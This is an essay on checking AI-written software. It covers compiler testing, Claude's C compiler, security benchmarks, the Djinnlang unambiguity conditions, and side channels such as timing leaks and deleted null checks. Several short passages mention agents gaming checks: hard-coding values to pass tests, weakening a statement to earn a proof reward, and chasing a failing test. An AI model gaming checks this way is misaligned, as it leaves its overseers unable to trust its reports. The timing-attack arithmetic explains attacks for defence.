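Programming languages have gaps too. Yang and colleagues mention a case that the developers of Google's Native Client found, in which routine changes to some C code led to a calculation whose result the C standard leaves undefined. The compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing, which the standard allowed. But the standard describes such gaps, so a tool like Csmith can avoid them, while nobody has a list of the gaps in English.

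An agent's output also varies from one run to the next. Programmers can discard compiled machine code because they can regenerate it from the source. Teams that use agents can keep the generated code, and their test results remain valid until somebody changes that code, so the variation matters less than it may seem. Making a model repeatable would not help much, because a small change to the wording of a request could still produce a very different program.

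The benefit of having many users carries over least. Each of FORTRAN's correction cards improved the translation of every later program. If someone discovers that a site's agent-written login check accepts empty passwords, the repair helps only that site. The same model may have written thousands of other login checks, some with the same fault and some with different ones, and each owner has to find the faults separately. An AI company can use such reports to train a model that makes the mistake less often, but this does not repair programs already running. Their owners could ask the new model to rewrite them, but they would then have new programs to check.

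### Checking each translation

People can also make up for an unreliable translator by checking its output each time. Compiler researchers already do this with Alive2, a tool that compares code before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the new version behaves only in ways the original allowed. *Optimization-Directed Fuzzing for Continuous Translation Validation* (Kwon, Jang et al., 2025) used such a tool to check how compilers translated automatically generated programs, and found errors in LLVM and in TurboFan, which compiles JavaScript. If such a check succeeds, it doesn't matter whether the translator would produce the same output again or whether anybody has used it before.

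De Moura (2026) makes the same argument for AI in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* De Moura created Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models can also write proofs for a computer to check. A model could write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. A checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, could then check every step of the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model.

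This is a good answer to the worries about varying output and unfamiliar programs, but it does not help when the instructions are in English, because a check needs something definite to check against. Comparing programs as Csmith's users do has the same problem. Suppose two agents write login code from the same sentence, and only one program locks the account after five wrong guesses. The sentence allows both behaviors, so the comparison shows that a decision is missing but not which program is right.

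### A C compiler written by Claude

Compilers are relatively easy to check, and in early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude write one. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and compile the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

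Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of the effort into the tests and other feedback, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Compiling Linux was difficult because all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, so the agents could work on different bugs at the same time.

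The finished compiler had clear weaknesses:

- It could not produce sufficiently compact code for one early stage of starting Linux on a PC (over 60 kilobytes, where Linux allows 32), so it called GCC for that step.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's instead.
- Its machine code was less efficient with every optimisation turned on than GCC's with every optimisation turned off.
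- It could not compile every project, and new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that already worked.

Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' products by breaking into them, is uneasy about people deploying software they have never personally verified. Carlini warns that it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

In this case, the tests had missed a lot of wrong code. A report on GitHub showed that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen. These results aren't directly comparable with the 99%, because one random program can exercise far more features than one ordinary test. But the agents had also spent two weeks working towards the ordinary tests, whereas the random programs were new to them.

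Regehr (2026), who helped create both generators, then tried to repair the compiler. Whenever the compiler mistranslated a YARPGen program, Regehr used another tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then asked OpenAI's agent Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, the compiler had no detected errors on about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith. If the true error rate were above 0.0015%, the chance of seeing no errors in 200,000 programs would be less than 5% (0.999985²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

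This counts against one of de Moura's criticisms, that the compiler used hard-coded values to satisfy its tests and would not generalise. Regehr thought this could easily have been true, but 11 repairs were enough for the part of C that the two generators cover. Most of the bugs were basic mistakes, such as mishandling the conversion between signed and unsigned numbers. Regehr is sure that more bugs remain in the rest of C. For example, Csmith generated no text strings in 2011, and a login check has to compare them.

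Regehr also had advantages that most people checking AI-written software lack. C has a detailed standard, and GCC and LLVM could supply the right answer for almost any test program. The operator who had an agent build her healthcare platform had no second, trusted platform to compare it with.

Even then, Regehr did not read the repairs. He wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." He was reviewing at the level of intent, but his expertise still mattered. One of the shrunken programs contained undefined behaviour, so it had no right answer, and Codex went badly wrong trying to make the compiler handle it. Regehr noticed and threw the work away. Someone who didn't know C might have seen only that the agent had made a failing test pass.

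## Decisions the specification leaves to the model, and how to close them

Unlike a C compiler, most software has no detailed standard and no trusted equivalent to compare it with. A huge number of programs can satisfy a specification of one or two sentences. The model writes one of them, and the person who approved the specification may never learn what the others were.

The login check's specification, "Let the user in if and only if the password is right", settles only when the answer is "in" and when it is "out". A working login page needs many more decisions, such as these:

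| Decision | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong guesses to allow | Any number | Five, then a wait of 15 minutes |
| What to show after a refusal | "No account has this email address" or "Wrong password", whichever applies | "Email address or password not recognised" in both cases |
| What to write in the log | Everything the user typed | The account, the time and the result |

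If guesses are unlimited, an attacker who can make 100 a second can try the million most common passwords in under three hours, while a limit of five guesses every 15 minutes stretches that to more than five years. The more specific error messages show an attacker which email addresses have accounts, which may be the most sensitive information on a clinic's website. A log of everything typed contains customers' passwords in readable form, and more people can usually read a log than the password database.

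The alternatives have drawbacks too. If five wrong guesses lock an account, anyone can lock a customer out on purpose. The vague message is a nuisance to people who have forgotten which email address they used. The site's owner should weigh these drawbacks, but an owner who reviews only the specification and a demonstration may not know there is a choice to make.

A formal proof that Beh(p) ⊆ S would not help here, because a behaviour of the login check, as defined earlier, includes neither the wording of the refusal nor the log. Both programs in each of those rows would pass. Read strictly, the specification even forbids the limit on guesses, because the program refuses a correct password during the 15-minute wait.

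### How often working code is insecure

Several benchmarks test whether models write secure code when their instructions don't mention security. Each benchmark gives the model a description of what a program should do, then runs tests the model has not seen on the code it writes. Functional tests check whether the program works, and security tests check whether attacks on it succeed.

In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, models write 392 small programs of the kind that run behind a website, in six programming languages. In the original results, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones write more secure code.

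SusVibes uses larger projects and real mistakes. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched open-source Python projects for changes in which a developer had fixed a security flaw. They went back to the version before the fix, removed the whole affected feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The tests came from the projects, including those developers had added with the fix. Zhao and colleagues checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that depended on one solution. The 186 tasks cover 79 kinds of weakness.

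The agent with the best functional score in that study wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. In one case, it wrote a password function for the web framework Django that worked but revealed through its response time which usernames existed.

These scores are now history. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes on newer models.

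| Date | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The April scores come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the September result for Claude, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the other September result. Endor Labs excludes tasks whose security tests require details that nobody would be likely to guess, and it gives no credit for fixes that a model remembered from training, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Still, the secure share of working code seems to have roughly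 doubled in under a year, though it remains below half. In separate tests, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LSCBench, the broadest test so far. It has 450 tasks based on 150 real security flaws in seven programming languages. Each flaw gives three tasks, in which an agent has to write the affected function, the affected files, or a larger part of the project. Five security experts removed anything from the specifications that gave away the fix or pushed the agent towards the flaw. To make sure that the security tests examined what a program does, they also pasted the lines of the fix into the flawed code as comments and checked that the code still failed each test.

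Five of the six models passed the functional tests on about 90% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks. It did so at all three sizes for only about 12% of the flaws, so one secure solution was poor evidence that it would avoid the same flaw next time.

These percentages don't measure the rate of insecure code in ordinary software, because every SusVibes task comes from a place where a human developer made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured flaws whose fixes touched many files and lines. Plenty of code, such as a function that adds up a column of figures, offers far fewer chances for such mistakes than a login check does.

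### Which decisions models get wrong

LSCBench also shows that some flaws are much harder for models to avoid than others.

| Kind of flaw | What safe code has to do | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for the data | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep users out of other folders | 24.3% |
| Injection | Prevent input from running as a command | 23.9% |
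| Deserialisation | Limit which objects an uploaded file can create | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject harmful input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch addresses that an attacker supplies | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold data that the user should not see | 0.7% |

The last figure is one attempt out of 144 and covers only eight flaws, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the order makes sense. A careful programmer checks the limits of a piece of memory as part of writing good code, and customers have no preference about it. Which data to withhold is a policy decision that depends on who will use the program and who might attack it, and the specification did not mention it. The login check's error messages and log are also policy decisions of this kind.

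One Endor Labs test involved the error log in Home Assistant, software that controls devices in people's homes. An old version let anyone on the network read the log without logging in. Compagna reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model tested that wrote this feature securely. The model had first read the code that serves files and noticed that this route skipped the check on who was making the request.

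When the specification leaves a choice open, the model often follows common practice. One LSCBench specification required a program to read files in YAML, a text format for structured data, without specifying how. Kimi-K3 called the YAML library in its default mode, which creates any type of object that an uploaded file names. Its program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's restricted mode, and their programs passed both sets of tests. The two modes differ by a few words of code, and ordinary files work with either.

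Models also copy the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the code at 20 places where real C and C++ projects had once had a memory flaw, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that built correctly and withstood the known attack was 91% with safe examples nearby and 42% with unsafe ones. The average gap across five models was 35.4 percentage points.

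Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so an agent can recognise a bad choice it has just made if asked. An old project with many flaws tends to acquire more, and a reviewer who asks for code "in the same style as the rest" makes this worse. When Sun and colleagues tested such an instruction, it widened the gap.

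### What a general request for security achieves

The obvious remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking the agent to make its program secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. There is little reason to leave such a sentence out of a specification.

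But more than half of the tasks remained insecure or unfinished, and the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or forged requests. A reminder to be secure doesn't specify which data the business wants to withhold. Naming the type of weakness may not be enough either. When Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the exact category of weakness that each task involved, its secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. They tested a 2025 model, and newer ones may make better use of the hint.

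A reviewer cannot tell from a model's better scores which of its programs are secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each in the Endor Labs test, but that the same run required about $7,800 of human review, because nobody could pick out the secure fixes without reading them all. Endor Labs, which wants to sell an alternative to that review, could identify the secure programs in its benchmark only because somebody had already found each flaw and written a test for it.

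### Djinnlang and the unambiguity condition

Another approach is to refuse to build anything until the specification leaves no decision open. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, describe a programming language that works this way. It has four steps:

1. A person writes constraints, which are facts that must hold between a program's inputs and its output. The person writes no executable code.
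2. An ordinary translator, with no AI in it, converts the constraints into Dafny, an existing language with a built-in verifier. It also produces a list of proof obligations, which are statements that need a proof, and leaves gaps for the code and the proofs.
3. A coding agent fills the gaps. It runs the verifier, reads the errors and tries again until everything passes.
4. The final check translates the constraints afresh, in case the agent has altered them, and confirms that every obligation is still there word for word. It also searches for commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. If the verifier then accepts the result, Dafny's compiler turns the code into a program.

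The obligations include proofs that the code meets the constraints, as in most formal verification. The unusual one concerns the constraints themselves. Write pre(x) for "x is a permitted input" and q(x, o) for "output o satisfies every constraint for input x". The unambiguity condition is

∀x, o₁, o₂. pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂,

which means that no permitted input has two different acceptable outputs. The existence condition is

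∀x. pre(x) ⇒ ∃o. q(x, o),

which means that every permitted input has at least one. If both hold, each input has exactly one acceptable output, and the model can decide only how to compute it.

For example, a Djinnlang program for finding the largest number in a list has a precondition, that the list contains at least one number, and two constraints on the result r:

- r is in the list.
- Every x in the list satisfies x ≤ r.

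To prove unambiguity, suppose that o₁ and o₂ both satisfy the constraints. Since o₂ is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds o₁, we have o₂ ≤ o₁. By the same argument, o₁ ≤ o₂, so they are equal. A valid output exists because any non-empty list of whole numbers has a largest one.

Without the constraint "r is in the list", the answer 3 still satisfies the remaining constraint for the list 3, 1, 2, but so do 4 and 1,000. The unambiguity condition is then false for o₁ = 3 and o₂ = 4, so no agent can prove it, and the program does not compile. In ordinary work with a coding agent, this gap would probably go unnoticed, because the agent would guess what the person meant and return 3.

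The existence condition catches the opposite mistake. If the person forgets to exclude empty lists, the proof fails because no r can be in an empty list. Lahiri's weak specification for the elements that two lists share would also fail to compile, because for the lists [1, 2] and [2, 3] it accepts both the right answer and an empty list.

### What unambiguity would do for the login check

Suppose the login check is a Djinnlang function that takes the stored password and the typed one and returns "in" or "out". The one-sentence specification gives exactly one answer in every case, so it meets both conditions, but it still doesn't limit guesses. To add a limit, the person would have to make the number of recent failures an input, and only someone who had already thought of the limit would do that.

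The other two decisions are better controlled. If the function also returns a message and the constraints do not determine its wording, both messages in the table are acceptable, so unambiguity fails and the person has to choose. Djinnlang makes people list, in order, every action that affects the outside world, so the model cannot add a log entry that nobody requested, even one the owner needed but forgot to list.

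So the condition removes the model's freedom over everything the specification mentions, and any decision the person overlooks is settled the same way every time. This makes the program predictable, but it also means the login check will always allow unlimited guesses.

Henniger and colleagues would like a later version to allow some freedom where it does no harm, such as in the exact wording of an error message. That would be convenient for most messages, but the wording on a login page can reveal who has an account, so someone would have to decide which messages are harmless.

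### What two models achieved with Djinnlang

Henniger and colleagues had two models each build a Sudoku solver, a data compressor, and a virtual machine for a small language. The table covers each model's first accepted version of each program.

| Program | Lines of constraints | Proof obligations | Lines of code: Fable 5.1 | Lines of code: Astra | Cost: Fable 5.1 | Cost: Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
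| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | 303 | 76 | $51 | $4 |
| Compressor | 81 | 63 | 448 | 72 | $236 | $9 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 132 | 257 | 187 | $73 | $3 |

Both models proved all 256 obligations. Henniger and colleagues then gave each model one round to make its programs faster. Including that round, Claude Fable 5.1 took about 21 hours and cost $1,026, and GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost $47.

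The cheaper programs were much slower. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Fable's improved solver took 0.13 seconds and Astra's took 47.8. Astra's first compressor had a proof that it met its specification, but it crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. The constraints covered only the programs' outputs, and the proofs assumed there was enough memory to produce them.

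Reading the constraints instead of the code saves effort only when the code is complicated. Astra's first compressor has 72 lines of code, while its specification has 81. Fable's fastest virtual machine has 1,440 lines, but a reviewer can skip them and read the same 166 lines of constraints as before. An agent can also rewrite the program for speed without anyone having to review it again.

The largest test was Djinnlang's own translator, which Henniger and colleagues wrote in Djinnlang. Astra turned 4,088 lines of constraints into 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. This took several days and cost an estimated $1,950. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes in the constraints while the researchers were still drafting them.

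The running time and cost suit programs that people write once and use for years. Djinnlang cannot handle programs in which several processes share data at once. It also does not protect against leaks through timing, and a bug in the verifier could let a bad program through. If the agent finds no proof, the person gets only a timeout and cannot tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is difficult or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four programs, but a contradiction in a draft specification could go unrecognised for hours.

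People also have to be able to read the constraints. An AI model wrote the specifications for the three test programs, and the researchers, who are experts in formal specification, checked them carefully. But the operator who had an agent build her healthcare platform was not even a software expert.

### Restating the request for the user to check

Astrogator tries to solve that problem with a formal language that looks more like English. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built the tool for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing many computers at once. A formal query restates the user's English request, using similar concepts but with an exact meaning. The user confirms that the query matches what they meant, and Astrogator then tries to prove that the AI-written program satisfies it.

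On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. Missing an incorrect program could do more harm than failing to verify a correct one, which wastes time.

Some errors that Councilman and colleagues saw would be hard to notice from results. One task was to set a permanent value for a named setting. A correct program looks for an existing line that starts with the name and an equals sign, and replaces it. Some AI-written programs searched for the name without the equals sign, so a program that set "key" could overwrite a different setting called "keys". Anyone who then checked "key" would find the right value.

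Astrogator can accept more than one program for the same request. If a user asks for a copy of some code, the program may first reinstall a tool that is already there. This is harmless, and forbidding it would be needlessly restrictive. Other choices left to the program do matter. The request "create a file at /some/path" does not specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. Councilman and colleagues expect the formal query to permit more than the user intended, because it can include only what the user expressed. They want the system to find such gaps and ask the user about them.

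This probably suits most people better than Djinnlang, since they have to understand only a restatement of their own request. But its range is narrow, because someone has to design the query language around the concepts of one field, and Councilman and colleagues think their verification method is unlikely to work for every programming language.

### Specifications that are precise but wrong or empty

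A specification can allow exactly one answer for every input and still describe the wrong program. If someone specifying the list-maximum program types r ≤ x instead of x ≤ r, the constraints describe the smallest number. Every list still has exactly one answer, so both conditions hold, and an agent can prove that its program meets the specification.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever the program does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, retell an example from research on AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. There is therefore no case in which the condition holds and the conclusion fails, so the false statement becomes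 provable.

The same thing could happen to the login check:

"For every account whose password has fewer than eight characters and more than 12, the check refuses every wrong password."

A program that lets everybody in satisfies this, because no such account exists. A reviewer who sees "refuses every wrong password" next to a note that the proof succeeded could easily be reassured. Djinnlang's two conditions alone would not catch the mistake, since both apply only to permitted inputs and here no inputs are permitted. Another obligation would help somewhat, because it requires any code that calls a function to prove that its input is permitted. That proof would fail as soon as the rest of the program tried to use the login check.

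Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. They think the difficult part has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications, and the studies they cite support this. In one, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI-written specifications for programs left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

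A formal model of a program can go wrong in the same way. When researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, it returned essentially the model from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof can earn the reward by weakening the statement it has to prove.

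### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone writes the program, and the simplest way is with examples. For the login check, a person might go through these cases:

| Case | What the one-sentence specification requires | What the owner probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Right password | In | In |
| Wrong password | Out | Out |
| Empty password, on an account with none set | Unclear | Out |
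| Right password, just after 50 wrong guesses | In | Out, for a while |

The first two rows confirm what everybody expected. The third reveals a gap and the fourth a mistake, and the owner can settle both without reading any code. For each example, it is worth checking that the specification both accepts the right output and rejects a wrong one, because even a weak specification can easily pass the first check. Trying to write examples also exposes empty specifications, which no output can satisfy, such as one that requires a password to have fewer than eight characters and more than 12.

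Another way is mutation, which means making deliberately wrong programs and checking whether the specification rejects them. Here are three wrong programs for finding the largest number in a list, tested against the full specification and two weakened versions of it.

| Wrong program | Both constraints | Without "r is in the list" | Without "x ≤ r" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the largest number plus one | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
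| Returns the first number | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Returns the smallest number | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Each wrong program that the specification accepts exposes something the specification doesn't settle. The specification for the login check would reject a program with a master password and one that locks everybody out. It would accept one that tells strangers which email addresses have accounts, so the owner could add a rule about what the messages may reveal.

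This is a more systematic version of O'Reilly's suggestion that a second agent should attack the draft. It works only if a person or model identifies the relevant incorrect program. The LSCBench results are discouraging here, since models asked for secure code still did little to address which data to withhold. A person who knows the business may have to supply those cases.

People can also state the same requirement in two different ways and have a verifier look for contradictions. Henniger and colleagues recommend this, despite the usual advice that programmers avoid repetition. One of their examples turns a whole number into text. The main constraint calculates each character from the remainder after dividing by 10, and two redundant constraints require every character to be between "0" and "9". If someone types 100 instead of 10, the text for 42 would have to end in the character 42 places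 after "0", which is "Z". The constraints then contradict each other, so no output can satisfy them, and the person learns of the mistake before the program is written.

The two statements can also come from different people or models. If both are formal, a verifier can try to prove them equivalent, and if the proof fails, it may produce an input on which they differ. When a formal model is meant to describe existing code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This takes little effort and finds some of the differences, but it cannot prove that the model and the code match.

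A second version helps only where the two versions contain different mistakes. In LSCBench, the best model wrote a working and secure program for 113 of the 450 tasks, and at least one of the six models did so for 198, so asking a second model would often have revealed a disagreement. No model did so for the other 252 tasks.

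## Properties that exist only in lower layers

A limit on password guesses is easy to add to a specification once somebody thinks of it. Some properties are harder to add because the layer under review has no terms for them. The login check's specification maps an account and a typed password to "in" or "out". It does not cover how long the answer takes, what stays in memory afterwards, or what the processor does while it waits for data, and an attacker can exploit all of these.

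The programmer Joel Spolsky stated the general problem as a law in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use something complicated without knowing how it works. It leaks when the hidden workings affect them anyway. For example, the internet protocol TCP delivers data complete and in order over a network that guarantees neither. TCP can make up for small losses, but data still arrives slowly if the network is overloaded and doesn't arrive at all if the cable is broken. Similarly, in some databases, one query can run thousands of times slower than another that is logically equivalent.

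The words "to some degree" make Spolsky's law hard to refute. Most of his examples are nuisances that people notice. When a query is slow, somebody looks for the reason. Spolsky worries that this person has to understand the lower layer, so abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". A security leak is worse for someone who reviews only the intent, because the program can reveal a secret while still giving the right answers.

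### A password check that leaks through its timing

The login check described earlier, which stops at the first wrong letter, always gives the right answer. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess for each correct letter at the start.

Suppose the password is "sunlight", and an attacker knows that it has eight lower-case letters. The attacker tries aaaaaaaa, baaaaaaa and so on, timing each refusal. The refusal of saaaaaaa takes longest, so the first letter is s. Among the guesses that start with s, suaaaaaa takes longest, so the second letter is u. The attacker recognises the last letter because the answer changes from "out" to "in". This takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, although there are 26⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ possible passwords.

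Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat them. Suppose each extra letter adds 10 nanoseconds, and refusal times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1,000 nanoseconds. If the attacker measures each guess n times, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1,000 × √(2/n) nanoseconds. With n = 180,000 this is about 3.3 nanoseconds, so a true difference of 10 is three standard errors and fairly easy to spot. The attack then takes about 37 million attempts, or a little over four days at 100 attempts a second. Trying every password at that rate would take 66 years.

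An ordinary limit of five guesses every 15 minutes would stretch the 37 million attempts to more than 200 years, so a decision in the specification can sometimes stop attackers from exploiting a leak in a lower layer. Well-built sites also store and compare only scrambled versions of passwords, which prevents an attacker from matching the stored value one letter at a time.

However, programs also compare other secrets, such as the signature on a token that proves a user has already logged in. Amplifying compared code written by Claude and Codex and found that Codex wrote its own token-signing code in at least two of six sessions. That code did not compare signatures in a way that hides timing. Six sessions are too few to estimate a rate. The Django password function described earlier also leaked through its timing. In both cases, a reviewer who tried the finished login would have seen it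 work.

The usual remedy is constant-time code, which *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) defines as code whose execution does not depend on secret inputs. A constant-time login check compares all eight letters every time. More generally, programmers avoid branches (points where a program chooses what to run next) that depend on a secret. They also avoid using a secret to choose a memory address. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so an attacker may be able to tell from timing which addresses a program has used.

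### Why a correct translation can reveal a secret

A program often has to choose between two values, x and y, according to a secret bit. Here are two ways to do it:

```
r = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
r = x if bit is 1, otherwise y
```

In the first line, the mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. Both lines always give the same r. If a behaviour records only inputs and outputs, the two lines have the same behaviours, so each is a valid refinement of the other. But the first line carries out the same operations whatever the bit is, while the second may branch on it. Cryptographers write the first line to hide the bit, but a compiler may replace it with the second because the second can run faster.

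Including timing in the behaviours would not be enough. C puts no limit on how long an operation takes, so a fast run and a slow run are both acceptable. The difference in duration can still reveal the bit, as with the delays in Jaeger and Hardin's login manager.

Write Obs(p, s) for everything an attacker can observe when a program runs with public input p and secret s. The program keeps its secret if

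Obs(p, s₁) = Obs(p, s₂)

for every p and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂. This condition compares two runs, whereas ordinary refinement checks one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit, described earlier, fails for the same reason.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) studies optimisations that researchers have formally proved correct but that still break security. It emphasises a different cause, which is that the proofs cover the program's state but not the machine's, such as old data in memory or the time an instruction takes. Both explanations are needed. A proof cannot protect timing that its model leaves out. Once the model includes timing, a compiler could keep secrets safe by preserving the exact time of every run, but then it could never make a program faster, so a useful guarantee has to compare pairs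 of runs.

### A check that disappeared from Linux

Some failures start with undefined behaviour, which also makes C compilers hard to test. If a run of the source code involves undefined behaviour, any machine code is a valid refinement of that run.

In 2009 this allowed an attack on Linux's tun driver, which lets ordinary programs act as network devices. According to GCVE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), users of a computer running Linux 2.6.30 or 2.6.30.1 could give themselves privileges they were not supposed to have. It happened as follows:

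1. A function received a pointer, which is the memory address of a record about the device, and immediately read a value from that record.
2. Only then did the source code check whether the pointer was null, meaning that it held address zero and there was no record. If so, the function was to stop with an error.
3. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C. GCC therefore assumed that the pointer could not be null after the first step, and deleted the check as unnecessary.
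4. Reading address zero normally causes a crash. But an attacker could put data there first, so the read succeeded, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) carried on with the attacker's data.

The check was in the source code but not in the machine code. A programmer reading the source might have noticed that the check came one step too late, but understanding why that mattered took more expertise. In the comments on Arch Linux's *null pointer dereference vulnerability in tun_chr_poll()* (2009), one person thought GCC had relied on address zero causing a crash, and another had to explain that GCC removed the check because the program had already used the pointer. An ordinary test would have found nothing, because ordinary programs do not put data at address zero.

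GCC could also have issued a warning. Sabin (2009), in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable*, asked why it had no warning for null checks that it removed as redundant. Brad Spengler, who wrote the attack, blamed the tun driver less than the practice of building Linux without a GCC option that keeps such checks. His point is fair, because correcting the driver would fix only one misplaced check, while the option would protect all the others as well.

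Tools can now detect much undefined behaviour while a program runs. *Crustify* (2026), a system in which AI agents write code to connect Rust programs with C libraries, uses several of these tools. Most of them add checks to the compiled program, but they find errors only in code that a test runs. Miri, which runs Rust programs more slowly but with stricter checks, does not check the C code that those programs call. Compiler developers can also define what an undefined operation does. LLVM's *Clang (In-Progress) Release Notes* for version 24 list a new option that does this for subtracting the addresses of two unrelated objects.

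### Passwords that stay in memory

Careful programmers make their programs erase secrets after use. D'Silva and colleagues give an example of a program that reads a password into a 64-character space, calculates a scrambled version, overwrites the password with zeros and returns the scrambled version. The program never reads that space again, so the zeros cannot affect the result. GCC's normal optimisations delete such writes, so the password may stay in memory, where another bug could expose it.

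The source code is misleading here because it includes a line that erases the password, and an auditor who reads that line may well approve the program. Testing the program's output would not reveal anything wrong either. To find the problem, someone would have to read the machine code or search the running program's memory for the password.

Other optimisations can cause similar problems. Suppose a program loads a secret only after checking that the user has the right privileges. If most users have them, a compiler may rearrange the program to load the secret first and clear it if the check fails. The final values are the same, but when the check fails, the program has briefly held in memory a secret it was never supposed to load.

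People disagree about who is at fault. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues report that compiler developers expect programmers to know the rules of the language, while programmers may wrongly assume their code is secure. Microsoft provides a special function for erasing secrets, but programmers have to know they need it. Turning off optimisation altogether could make programs about five times slower.

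Checking the compiler's output is also difficult. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a computer can quickly check whether deleting such writes preserves a program's results. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether the deletion creates a new leak, and even for programs with a finite number of states, this probably can't be decided efficiently. Their algorithm for deleting writes never creates a new leak, but it may keep some writes unnecessarily.

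### A branch that Clang added to Kyber

Kyber, now standardised as ML-KEM, is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its designers wrote the reference implementation, which other libraries copy, to avoid leaking information through timing. In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, Purnal (2024) reported that the compiler Clang could introduce such leaks when compiling the code.

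One function turns a secret 256-bit message into 256 numbers, each 1,665 if the corresponding bit is 1 and zero if it is 0. To avoid a branch, which could expose the bit to a timing attack, the source code turns each bit into a mask and combines the mask with 1,665. According to PQShield, Purnal's employer, Clang detected that the result could only be zero or 1,665 and produced a branch that skipped an instruction when the bit was 0.

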